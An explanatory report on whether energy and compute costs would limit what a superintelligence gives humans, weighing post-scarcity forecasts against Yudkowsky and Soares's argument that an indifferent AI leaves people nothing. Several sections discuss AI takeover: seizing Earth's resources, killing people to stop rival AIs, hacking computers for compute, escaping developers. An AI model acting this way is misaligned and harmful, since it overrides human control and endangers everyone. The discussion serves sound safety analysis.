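# Would Compute and Energy Costs Limit What a Superintelligence Gives to Humans?

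## What is being asked, and the amounts of energy involved

A singularity is a period in which AI improves itself and industry so fast that it remakes the economy within years. It might produce a superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a population of them, far better than people at nearly every task. Superintelligent systems could come to use or control most of the world's computing power and energy. AI researchers, economists and philosophers disagree about how much of either would then go to humans, with answers ranging from nothing to more than anyone could use.

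A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies run on about 800 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a billion watts). The Sun gives off roughly 480 trillion times as much. On these figures alone, an AI that captured even a small fraction of the Sun's output could keep everyone alive with a tiny share of the energy it collected.

An AI would still have to want to keep humans alive, even though doing so would take little of its energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that keeping forty-one stones in the house would cost next to nothing, yet almost nobody does it. Most people could also spare the sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but they don't. So the small amount of energy needed to keep humans alive doesn't show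 whether an AI would provide it. That depends on what else the AI could do with the energy, and on how much it would care about the difference.

### Opportunity cost, compute and energy

Economists call the first of those two things the opportunity cost of using a resource, which is the value of the best alternative use that the user gives up. Suppose a couple keep old furniture in their spare bedroom. They get no bill for this, but if a lodger would pay $700 a month for the room, the furniture costs them $700 a month in forgone rent. If no lodger would take the room at any price, the storage is free. A richer couple would forgo the same rent, although they may mind it less.

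A good part of the dispute about superintelligence is over whether the AI would always have a use for more energy. If it would, any energy it gives to humans is energy it could have used itself, however large the total. If at some point it runs out of uses, it can give away the rest without giving up anything it wants.

In this report, compute means the chips and energy needed to run AI systems. It would matter to a superintelligent economy roughly as labour matters to the present one. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which compute can do all economically valuable work. In his model, the economy eventually grows as fast as its stock of compute, because compute does the essential work.

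More compute gives an AI more copies of itself, more thought on each problem, and more speed. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists several advantages AIs have over people besides being cleverer. They have a higher serial speed, meaning they take successive steps of thought faster than a brain can. Many instances can learn in parallel and merge what they have learned into one mind. A mind can also split into any number of copies with trivial effort. This is true of making the copies, which only requires duplicating files, but less true of running them, since each running copy needs chips and power. More chips only partly help with speed, which also depends on how good the chips are.

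The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Energy Review 2026* found that data centres, which run AI as well as other software, made up half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025. Worldwide, their demand rose 17 percent that year while total electricity demand rose 3 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). They still contributed only a small part of the global increase.

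Energy is a more convenient measure than compute because its units don't change. Chips change from year to year, and a superintelligence would presumably design far better ones, so a figure given in today's chips would soon be out of date.

### Who is in charge

The same question has different answers depending on who decides, and there are three situations to keep apart.

If people own and direct the AI, it does what its owners want, and how much each person receives depends on property, taxes, law and the owners' generosity. The AI's own preferences have little effect. Most people might own very little of the AI, so human ownership doesn't guarantee plenty for everyone.

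The AI might instead be in charge and indifferent, meaning its goals give human welfare no weight, positive or negative. It would provide for people if they were useful to it or could force it to, or if their survival were a side effect of something it was going to do anyway. Otherwise it might give them nothing.

Or the AI might be in charge and benevolent, valuing human welfare for its own sake. Energy it used for humans would still be unavailable for anything else. It may see other good uses for that energy, and it may also care about other beings.

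There are degrees between indifference and benevolence. The LessWrong essay just mentioned is largely about AIs that hold power permanently and care about people only minimally. It predicts that people would survive and avoid bad treatment if arranging this took a trivial amount of the AIs' resources and posed no risk to them. The energy figures help to judge whether the first condition holds.

An argument that works for one of these situations often fails for another. For example, an economist who works out what wages people would earn alongside AI normally assumes that contracts hold and that nobody seizes the workers' land. That assumption is reasonable if people are in charge, but it is in doubt if they aren't.

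### Four levels of provision

"Provision" here means the resources that an AI leaves or gives to humans. It comes at four levels.

1. Survival: enough food, warmth and air to keep human bodies alive, wherever they happen to be.
2. A habitable Earth: the planet keeps a climate and a living world that people can inhabit, which requires above all that sunlight goes on reaching it.
3. A comfortable life with AI services: good housing, medicine and travel, plus compute for AI systems that work on people's behalf.
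4. A growing share: people hold some fraction of all resources, so that what they have rises as the total rises.

Humanity could survive even if Earth became uninhabitable. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one commenter suggested that a superintelligence might find it most efficient to turn the biosphere into computing hardware, and that humanity might survive even this if the AI had first learned to run human minds on computers. A less exotic possibility is that the AI would move people into sealed habitats. In either case, predictions that humans would survive and that Earth would stop being a home for people would both be correct.

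Yudkowsky keeps these two levels apart in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He estimates that keeping everyone's body running takes 800 gigawatts. He treats leaving Earth its sunlight as a separate and much larger amount, which he expresses as a fraction of the Sun's total output. Two people can agree on these facts and still argue about whether humans need a lot of energy, because one has the 800 gigawatts in mind and the other has the sunlight.

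### The amounts

Power is energy per unit of time, and a watt is one joule per second. The table lists the five amounts that matter most, each with its share of the Sun's output.

| | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| One human body | 100 W | 2.6 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 8 billion human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ W (800 gigawatts) | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| World energy use, 2025 | about 2 × 10¹³ W (20 terawatts) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
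| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 1 |

The figure for the body is rounded. *Definition of a maximum threshold of direct solar radiation exposure*, a study of pedestrians in hot weather, gives about 100 watts for a person at rest, based on the standard rate for someone sitting quietly (58.1 watts per square metre of skin) and the skin area of an average European man (about 1.8 square metres). *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the average adult's food at about 2,800 kilocalories a day, or 130 watts, of which 95 go to metabolism and the rest to movement and labour. At 130 watts each, 8 billion people would need about 1,040 gigawatts instead of 800, a difference that hardly matters on this scale. It matters more that both figures count only the energy in the food, because growing the food takes a good deal more.

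Two recent counts put world energy use at about 20 terawatts (trillions of watts). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives 600 exajoules for 2025, an average of 19.0 terawatts (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports the IEA's figure for the same year as 655 exajoules, or 20.8 terawatts. Part of the gap is probably because the Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, which leaves out the firewood that families gather for themselves.

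Sunlight takes a little geometry. By the time the Sun's light has travelled the distance *d* to the Earth, it has spread over an imaginary sphere with radius *d* and area 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of that light with area π*R*². Its share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives 6.378 million metres for the Earth's radius at the equator and 149.6 billion metres for the distance to the Sun. *R* / 2*d* is then 2.13 × 10⁻⁵, and its square is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Multiplying by the Sun's output, 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, gives 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts. Satellites measure the sunlight at the Earth's distance at 1,361 watts per square metre, and multiplying that by the area of the Earth's disc also gives 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts. The two results must agree,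 because astronomers calculate the Sun's output from that same satellite measurement.

Yudkowsky got his figure for the share, 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, from a chatbot, then confirmed its order of magnitude from the radius and the distance. The If Anyone Builds It website correctly gives the share as "one part in 2.2 billion", but the percentage next to it is a hundred times too large.

To collect much of the other 2.2 billion parts, an AI would need something like a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors around the Sun that together capture most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960, and building one is far beyond present engineering.

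A swarm of that kind inside the Earth's orbit would block the planet's sunlight unless its builder left a gap, so ordinary daylight counts as something the builder provides. Keeping the planet habitable takes far more power than giving everyone a comfortable life, at least by present standards of comfort. The sunlight that falls on the Earth is nearly 9,000 times what the world economy uses and more than 200,000 times what human bodies use. Average energy use today is 2.3 kilowatts per person on the Energy Institute's figures, with about 8.6 in the United States and 0.45 in Africa. Everyone could live at the American rate on less than a two-thousandth of the Earth's sunlight. How much AI services would add is unknown, since it depends on how much thinking people would want done for them.

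A growing share would involve far more energy. One percent of the Sun's output, divided among 8 billion people, would be about 480 terawatts each, or about 24 times what all of humanity uses now. Nobody needs that much to live well. People who argue for a share on this scale do so for other reasons, such as fairness or influence over what happens to the rest.

All these comparisons assume the AI can use the Sun's whole output, but for some time it would have much less. If it had only today's energy supply, those 800 gigawatts would take 4 percent of it, more than all of Africa's commercial energy use in 2025. A comfortable life for everyone would take more than the entire supply. The commenter who worried about the biosphere was making a point about this early period. On the view under discussion there, the only long-run limits are the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating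 expansion of the universe, but in the short run human and AI needs could conflict on one planet. An AI that prefers results sooner might then put finishing its immediate projects ahead of whatever slight value it placed on people surviving.

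## The view that abundance makes the question unimportant

Some economists, philosophers and heads of AI companies expect output to grow so much that providing for people would cost next to nothing. If they are right, the question of how much an AI economy would leave for humans matters little. Writers usually call this state post-scarcity. Strictly, the term means that goods are so plentiful that nobody has to choose between uses of them, but many writers mean only that everyone has the basics.

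### Four forecasts of abundance

This idea predates computers. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during a depression, that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher within a century. He based this on compound growth, and gave the example of the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested part of it, and Keynes calculated that each pound she invested, growing at 3¼ percent a year, had become £100,000.

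Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which are for things that make people feel superior to others. He thought relative needs might have no limit, but that people could soon satisfy their absolute needs well enough to turn their energies elsewhere. In that sense, he thought, humanity might solve its "economic problem" within a hundred years, if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. He forecast a comfortable life, and only for the richer countries.

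In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He writes that with both, and with "good governance", people "can theoretically have anything else". He is describing a comfortable life with AI services. In his view, developers would first have to make AI systems reliably act on what people want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

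Elon Musk has made the boldest claims. In November 2025 he said that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*). In April 2026 he proposed a "universal high income", which the US government would pay by cheque to people who lose their jobs to AI. When asked who would get the penthouse if everybody were rich, he said everyone could have one, because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*. By July he was telling *The Economist* that money would be irrelevant by 2036. Musk is describing a lavish version of the comfortable life, and he doesn't claim that people would hold any particular share of the world's resources.

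Musk has also said that electricity and mass will remain constraints, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts 'money will stop being relevant in the future'* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the end of money, because if two people want the same electricity, something has to settle who gets it, and that is usually a price. According to Rogelberg's *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'* (2026), Musk argues that robots will "run out of things to do for humans" and that prices will fall as output outgrows the money supply. But even if prices fell a thousandfold, people would still need money to pay them. A government cheque would also be useless once money had gone, so the high income and the end of money would have to come at different times.

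The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) is more careful in *Deep Utopia*. He asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth. He therefore assumes, rather than argues, that people are provided for. Hammerton (2024) points out in a review of the book that Bostrom treats the end of scarcity as the shallow part of his subject. Most of the book is about what people would live for if AI could do everything better than they can.

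### How machines would produce it

All the recent versions of this view rely on much the same mechanism, which starts with AI taking over the work that people do. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) calls AI "synthetic labor", which firms can copy almost instantly, whereas a new human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train.

Altman then imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots mine the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, which build chip plants and data centres. At present, a firm that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If machines can also be the workers, that limit goes away. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who surveyed models of growth under advanced AI, describe such machines as capital that can "self-replicate". They found that it typically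 speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. If AI also does research, growth is faster still.

How fast a machine economy doubles depends on how quickly it can copy its own parts. The researcher Carl Shulman points out that some complex living things copy themselves in days, and he thinks a doubling every few months could be a conservative guess for a machine economy. The world economy has recently grown at roughly 3 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes about 23 years.

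Once no stage of production needs paid human labour, most of a product's remaining cost is energy, materials and land, plus whatever the owners of the machines can charge. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity.

Shulman uses the human brain to show how low that could be. A brain runs on 20 watts, so an hour of its work costs about a fifth of a cent in electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If people captured 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, each person's share would be about a million watts. With computers as efficient as brains, that could run 50,000 brain-sized AI workers, or 10,000 robots that each used as much power as a human body. At $100 an hour, around the clock, the 50,000 AI workers would do about $44 billion worth of work a year for each person alive. That figure is based on today's wages, which wouldn't last with so much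 competition, so the number of workers is a better measure.

Shulman also describes a more modest case in which each person can afford the equivalent of a team of hundreds of machine workers. At 20 watts each, 300 of them would use 6 kilowatts, which is less than the average American now uses for all purposes. If each also had a body that drew 100 watts, the team would need another 30 kilowatts. Giving 8 billion people a team like this, bodies included, would take about 14 times the world's present energy supply, but less than a five-hundredth of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

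The brain shows that physics allows such efficiency, but engineers may not reach it soon. Nvidia's H100 chip can draw 700 watts, and Shulman estimates that it does about as much computation as a brain.

Robots may advance more slowly than AI. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that people have been improving machines for two centuries and that progress in a mature technology gets harder. The price of AI output had fallen by three quarters in a year, but robots were still expensive and highly specialised. Marinescu expects full automation eventually and doubts only Musk's timeline. If robots arrive late, abundance will too, and the short-run conflict over limited energy will last longer.

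### The arithmetic of a fixed basket

Take a basket of goods for everyone on Earth that would cost 10 percent of world output today. That is about $1,500 a year per person, enough for basics in much of the world. If the basket stays the same and output doubles *n* times, its share of output is

10% / 2ⁿ

The table gives this share after 10, 20 and 30 doublings, along with two variations. In one, people's demands double every two times output doubles. In the other, the basket is fixed, but a tenth of its cost is land rent, which rises as fast as output.

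| Doublings | Output compared with today | Fixed basket | Demands grow half as fast | A tenth of the cost is land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 times | 1 part in 10,000 | 1 part in 320 | 1 part in 99 |
| 20 | 1 million times | 1 part in 10 million | 1 part in 10,000 | 1 part in 100 |
| 30 | 1 billion times | 1 part in 11 billion | 1 part in 330,000 | 1 part in 100 |

If output doubled every year, the three rows would describe the world in 10, 20 and 30 years. Musk's "several orders of magnitude" roughly matches the first row, since ten doublings are about three orders of magnitude.

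A more generous basket hardly changes the result. Giving everyone the present average American income would cost around six times world output. After six doublings of output, it would cost about a tenth of the total, and from there the table applies as before. The best argument for the view is that with a few more doublings, the economy can afford almost any fixed standard of living that people now consider comfortable.

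The doublings may not all happen. If energy use grew in step with output, after only ten doublings it would equal an eighth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. But even ten would cut the cost of the fixed basket to 0.01% of output.

### Would people's demands stay modest?

The last century partly tests this view. Incomes in Britain and the United States have risen about as much as Keynes predicted, but he also expected a working week of perhaps fifteen hours. Working hours in rich countries have fallen from more than 60 a week in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. People used most of the gain to buy more rather than work less, which Bostrom summarized as "Greed has triumphed over sloth" in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024).

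Altman also expects people to find new things to want, and writes that expectations and capabilities will rise "equally quickly". Taken literally, that would keep the basket at 10 percent of output however many times the economy doubled.

Demand for food and housing will probably level off, but demand for compute might not. For demand to keep pace through thirty doublings, each person would have to consume a billion times as much as now, and nobody can eat or live in that much. But people could ask for a great deal of thinking. Someone who wants a cure for a rare disease, or a proof of some theorem, could keep any number of AI researchers busy. Cheaper compute may also lead to more use, which economists call rebound.

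The number of claimants matters too. Keynes assumed no important increase in population, but there are now about four times as many people as when he wrote, and AI systems could multiply far faster. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that once one lineage of self-copying AIs appears, its numbers will grow exponentially. Everyone else, including those who don't want to reproduce, would then have to compete with it for resources. He guesses that futures without such a lineage would be unstable. A single AI or government in firm control might prevent one from starting, but human moderation alone wouldn't.

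### Would anybody supply the basket?

A tenth of world output would buy the basket for everyone today, but nobody has bought it for them. Growth reduces the share of output needed, which should help, but someone still has to choose to pay for the basket.

Musk predicted the end of money by 2036. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla agrees that the technology could support a comfortable life for all, but he replied that money would end "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). According to Rogelberg, Marinescu worries that the people who gain most from AI will ask afterwards why they should pay for everyone else. Altman once supported a universal basic income and now prefers collective ownership, which would give people a claim that doesn't depend on anyone's later goodwill. Khosla, Marinescu and Altman all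 assume that humans, not an AI, would be in charge.

### Goods that production cannot multiply

Some goods stay scarce no matter how much the machines produce. Economists call a good positional if its value depends on having more or better than other people. Bostrom's example on Clearer Thinking is two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. One has a 200-metre yacht, the other builds a 210-metre one, and the first adds 20 metres to his. No amount of growth can satisfy both. Musk's penthouses are similar. Robots could build everyone a large flat with a fine view, but only one flat can be at the top of each tower, and part of the appeal is living above everyone else in the building.

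In 1977 the economist Fred Hirsch argued that as people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on positional goods, whose supply is limited. The Economist suggests that this may continue after superintelligence. It calls "post-scarcity" a slightly misleading label because land, such as the centre of Paris, would also remain limited. Without settlements in space, people could spend much of their new wealth on housing, as they do in rich countries now.

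In the last column of the table, the manufactured part of the basket soon costs almost nothing, while the cost of the land stays at 1 percent of output. Judging by the past, it is reasonable to assume that rents will rise as fast as output. Eden and Kuruc, in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, report that payments for natural resources make up less than 5 percent of world income and that this share has shown no trend over half a century. The payments have therefore grown about as fast as the economy. Eden and Kuruc expect this to last partly because they think future populations will stay near the range of past experience, but billions of machine workers would be far outside that range.

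Human company is also limited, because an hour with a human nanny takes an hour of somebody's life. Shulman argues that few parents would insist on a human if they could have a robot that never tired and had learned from millions of other children. He may be right about nannies, but people seem less likely to accept a substitute for a particular friend or parent.

Bostrom accepts most of this. He told Clearer Thinking that not every preference can be satisfied even in a "solved world", his term for one where technology has overcome the practical problems of life. Some people would still want more, but they couldn't get it by working, because AI would do any job better and more cheaply. He also thinks some status contests are coordination failures, and that everyone could gain by agreeing to stop them. Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom understates the problem. People also want control over one another,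 which they can't all have, and Schwitzgebel expects this and competition for status to keep the world far from solved in a wide range of circumstances.

How much compute and energy people's rivalries use depends on how they compete. A footrace has only one winner but takes hardly any energy to hold, while a contest over the largest yacht can absorb as much as the contestants are able to spend. If people competed mostly through sport, art and games, competition for positional goods would cause disappointment but use little compute or energy. Human demands might never level off if people competed by spending instead.

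### Having enough and having no choices to make

Even if everyone has enough, people may still have to choose how to use limited resources. In a world with 300 machine workers for each person, nobody would need to go hungry or without medical treatment, but people would have to decide who lives by the sea, and whether the next power station should run medical research or a telescope. The forecasts of abundance give good reason to think that an AI economy could meet everyone's basic needs and much more, but little reason to think that it would run out of uses for energy. Musk concedes the physical constraints, and Bostrom says that some people may have unlimited appetites.

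The first claim is enough to show that there could be enough for people, but it doesn't settle what they would receive. After thirty doublings, the fixed basket costs one part in 11 billion of world output. But unless production methods improve, making it takes as much steel and electricity as it does today, and whoever controls the economy may want to use that steel and electricity for something else.

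## The view that an indifferent superintelligence would leave people nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that an indifferent AI in control of the economy would find another use for everything people need. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2024, and he and Soares returned to it in 2025 on their book's website. It has three premises:

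1. The AI has goals that more resources always serve at least a little better.
2. The AI could use any resource that it leaves to people for those goals instead.
3. The AI's goals give no weight to human welfare.

It follows that the AI leaves people nothing, however little they need.

An AI that has total resources *R* and leaves *h* to people has *R* − *h* for its own goals, and *V*(*R* − *h*) is how well it achieves them. If it gives people no weight, it chooses *h* to make *V*(*R* − *h*) as large as possible. By the first premise, *V* always rises with resources, so the best *h* is zero, whether *R* is one power station or every star in the galaxy.

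Growth can make the loss very small. Suppose *V* is the natural logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same amount, 0.69. If an AI had the Sun's whole output and gave up the Earth's share of it, *V* would fall by 0.00000000045. But the AI would get nothing in return, so it would have no reason to accept even that loss.

The argument also assumes that the AI would gain more from a resource than it uses up in taking it. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, discusses this for the energy stored in living things. He recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if that were true of the whole planet, burning the whole biosphere would yield less energy than the Sun puts out in 1/2000 of a second. Soares argues that an AI able to collect the Sun's output could still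 take the biosphere too, even though it would hardly seem to need it, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than the AI spends on collecting it.

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with what people have done to chimpanzees. Both chimpanzee species are endangered, although many people work to protect them and the people who destroy their habitat mostly mean them no harm. People wanted timber and land, and they took the chimpanzees' forests even though they had plenty of land elsewhere.

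One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that taking things from people could have more drawbacks for an AI than this suggests. People would fight an AI that tried to take them apart for their atoms. Laws or norms among AIs might forbid it, and other AIs might stop trusting one that did it. Since the same atoms are plentiful elsewhere, even a small drawback could outweigh the gain. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would want human bodies as raw material, but it is weaker for sunlight, because an AI that built a Dyson swarm would shade the Earth without having to attack anybody.

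### Arnault and the $77

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, whose wealth he gives as $170 billion. If Arnault gave away the same fraction of his wealth as the Earth receives of the Sun's light, he would give $77.18. He wouldn't notice the loss, but a stranger who asked him for $77 would probably get nothing.

The comparison shows that rich people don't give money away without a motive. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune at random in payments of $77, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more things than that to spend $77 on, so any particular one would probably be left out.

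The comparison doesn't show that the motive to give is absent. Arnault does give to charity, as commenters on the post pointed out. One put his giving at around $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. Someone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky had used Bill Gates in an earlier version and had addressed this objection there by arguing that Gates gives money away for his own purposes, and not to whoever asks. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open what an AI's purposes would be, and billionaires' habits are poor evidence about that. Yudkowsky calls the analogy narrow and writes that the phrase "if he wanted to" is doing "almost all of the work".

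Some commenters thought Arnault would refuse for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI. Giving $77 to everyone in the world would cost him about $620 billion, which he doesn't have, whereas humanity is asking for only one Earth. Another commenter answered by imagining a future AI that says each of its many predecessors would also want an Earth, and that people have no better claim to one than those predecessors do.

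People are also asking to keep something they already have, which seems more modest than asking for a gift. Most of us would think worse of Arnault for taking $77 from a stranger than for refusing to give a stranger $77. But to an AI that doesn't care about people, taking and refusing to give differ only in the effort involved, unless the AI follows some rule against taking what others have.

A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that AIs trained on human culture could learn to respect the boundaries of other beings without caring about humans in particular, and would leave a race of intelligent octopuses alone for the same reason. Such an AI might leave the Earth untouched even if it gave no weight to how well people's lives went. So the argument that an indifferent superintelligence would leave people nothing works only if the AI lacks both concern for people and any rule against crossing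 others' boundaries.

### Why it might withhold compute in particular

People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might have different goals and compete with the first for resources. Soares thinks this gives the first AI a reason to act against people even if it doesn't want anything they own.

An AI wouldn't need open-ended goals to worry about rivals. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an AI that wanted only one galaxy could still lose it to a rival. This worry would give it far more reason to take people's compute than their other resources, since people can train an AI in a data centre but not on a farm. An AI that worried only about rivals might leave people their food, houses and daylight, and even let them use AI services on computers that it controlled, but it would have good reason to stop them from running powerful AI systems of their own.

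Soares also thinks that people would try to evade any monitoring, and that killing them would be much easier than building a system that could reliably catch them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well under one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman added that several superintelligent AI police for every person would use little energy compared with human bodies.

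A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, or 48 kilowatts for each person alive. If computers were as efficient as brains, that would be enough to run about 2,400 guards per person, each with the computing power of a human brain. Superintelligent guards might each need more power than a brain, but Christiano's estimate leaves a large margin for that.

Participants in another forum discussion disagreed about whether the AI would need guards. One side argued that a ruling AI would have so much more compute than people that it could easily defeat any AI they managed to train. A sceptic agreed that an army of a billion soldiers wouldn't worry about a hundred, but was less sure how a fight between a large superintelligence and a small one would go. People would also have billions of years to try, and somebody might work out in their head how to build an AI and find somewhere to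 run it that the guards had missed. The sceptic added that the threat wouldn't have to be grave, since the AI would only need to find that living with people took more resources than killing them.

That last remark seems right for a completely indifferent AI. Guards use energy every year, and such an AI gets nothing from people that would make up for it. Christiano's estimate matters more for an AI with some slight concern for people, which might gladly give up so little. The estimate also describes an AI that has already won. Christiano accepts that a weak AI, or one at war with other AIs, might find killing most people the easiest way to win.

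### Would the AI always want more?

The first premise, that more resources always help, is easy to doubt. An AI whose goals could be fully met with the output of one large nuclear reactor, about a gigawatt, would take a twenty-thousandth of the energy the world uses now and have no use for the rest.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would probably have many goals, and that a single open-ended one would keep it from ever being fully satisfied. People stop wanting oxygen once they have plenty, but most would take much more wealth if they could get it easily, or improve the world if that were easy. Yudkowsky expects training to give an AI a jumble of perhaps a hundred goals. He thinks it could probably always do a little better at one of them by spending one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule).

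If each of a hundred goals independently had a 5 percent chance of being open-ended, there would be a 99.4 percent chance that at least one was. But the goals may not be independent, because the same training shapes all of them. If that training tends to produce limited goals, all hundred could be limited.

Even an AI with a single limited goal might go on acquiring resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. It could spend extra energy on checking that the car was red, and on defences to stop anyone from painting it blue. The AI values a red car at a fixed amount, but multiplies that amount by the probability that the car is red and will stay red. More sensors and stronger walls can always raise that probability slightly, say from 0.999999 to 0.9999999.

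This happens because the AI tries to make the probability as high as possible. An AI that aimed only for 99.9 percent would not have this reason to continue after reaching it. Economists and AI researchers use the term "satisficing" for accepting any option that is good enough.

Yudkowsky doubts that satisficing would last. A very lazy person who could build a hard-working servant might well do so to save effort from then on. Similarly, an AI that wanted only a good enough result could get one by building a successor that never stopped trying, or by changing itself into one. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium".

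This shows only that a satisficing AI might build such a successor. Many other options would also be good enough, and some would be less trouble. Developers might also train the AI to treat building a relentless successor as overdoing the job. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI would then need a complicated set of limits. It would have to push towards its goal but not too hard, avoid building anything that pushed harder, and not try too hard to get the balance right. They think a plain drive towards a result is simpler and more stable, and that training would produce only superficial laziness. They base this prediction on the failure of past research to find a simple and stable alternative. Anyone who expects researchers to find one has much less reason to accept the first premise.

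Companies may not want AIs with modest goals. Yudkowsky imagines OpenAI building an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would call this a failure and build another. AI companies promise to cure cancer and ageing, and an AI that gave up easily wouldn't manage either. So even if most superintelligences had modest goals, somebody might eventually build one that didn't, and it could take whatever the others had left unless they stopped it.

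Yudkowsky compares the effect of training with the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. Its programmers didn't have to give it a love of pawns, because a program that searches for winning positions will usually find that pawns help. It would be harder to write a version that won as often but let its opponents take a pawn or two.

The essay *Why AIs aren't power-seeking yet* argues that resources become more useful as tasks get longer. Someone with a week to organise a party won't start a company to pay for it, but someone with 30 years to reform a government might. When the essay appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks that took a human engineer about two hours. Gathering resources first would rarely be worthwhile on so short a task. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On a two-year project, an AI might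 gain by spending the first few days breaking into other people's computers to get more compute. The gain is larger if circumstances are likely to change, because general-purpose resources such as money help with unforeseen problems.

Persisting at a task is still different from having an open-ended goal. Stockfish defends its pawns throughout a game, but it doesn't try to get a faster computer, and it stops when the game ends. The essay accepts that an AI could be very good at making money for a company and still let the owners withdraw the money whenever they liked.

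*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, builds on a similar distinction. It agrees that strange motives would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term results as hard as it could. But it argues that developers don't need to build such AIs, and it is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about systems with intermediate abilities. An AI's goals might instead be local, limited to the task in front of it, or bounded, so that a fixed amount of resources would be enough to meet them.

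A superintelligence might also be impatient. If it discounted the future at 5 percent a year, a joule in a hundred years would be worth less to it than a hundredth of a joule now, and it would have little reason to build a Dyson swarm that took centuries to finish. It might still refuse to slow down for people, and Christiano lists this sort of impatience among the reasons an AI might kill humanity.

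Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many goals seem modest only because of a lack of opportunity. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they observe that many people who seem lazy grab as much as they can in a board game. Most of these people have never had an easy way to make a billion dollars, or clever servants to do all the work. An AI that seems content with a small computer today might behave differently once it could easily have a star.

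That is a good reason not to infer too much from how present systems behave, but it doesn't show that they have hidden ambitions. Some of an AI's wants may take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers meet such wants, so that an AI doesn't have to misbehave to get what it wants. But the AI may also want to take power from its developers. Redwood compares satisfying such an AI with feeding people who oppose their government, which can leave them more time to organise a rebellion. Developers who rely on an AI's goals being modest would therefore need to know all of its goals, including any it has never had a chance to act on.

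### Taking the Sun apart

An AI with open-ended goals might take more than the Sun's light. The researcher Jessica Taylor argued in 2025 that a sufficiently advanced AI would "eat" the Sun, meaning it would turn at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into computers and other machines. She expects this within 10,000 years and thinks that estimate is cautious.

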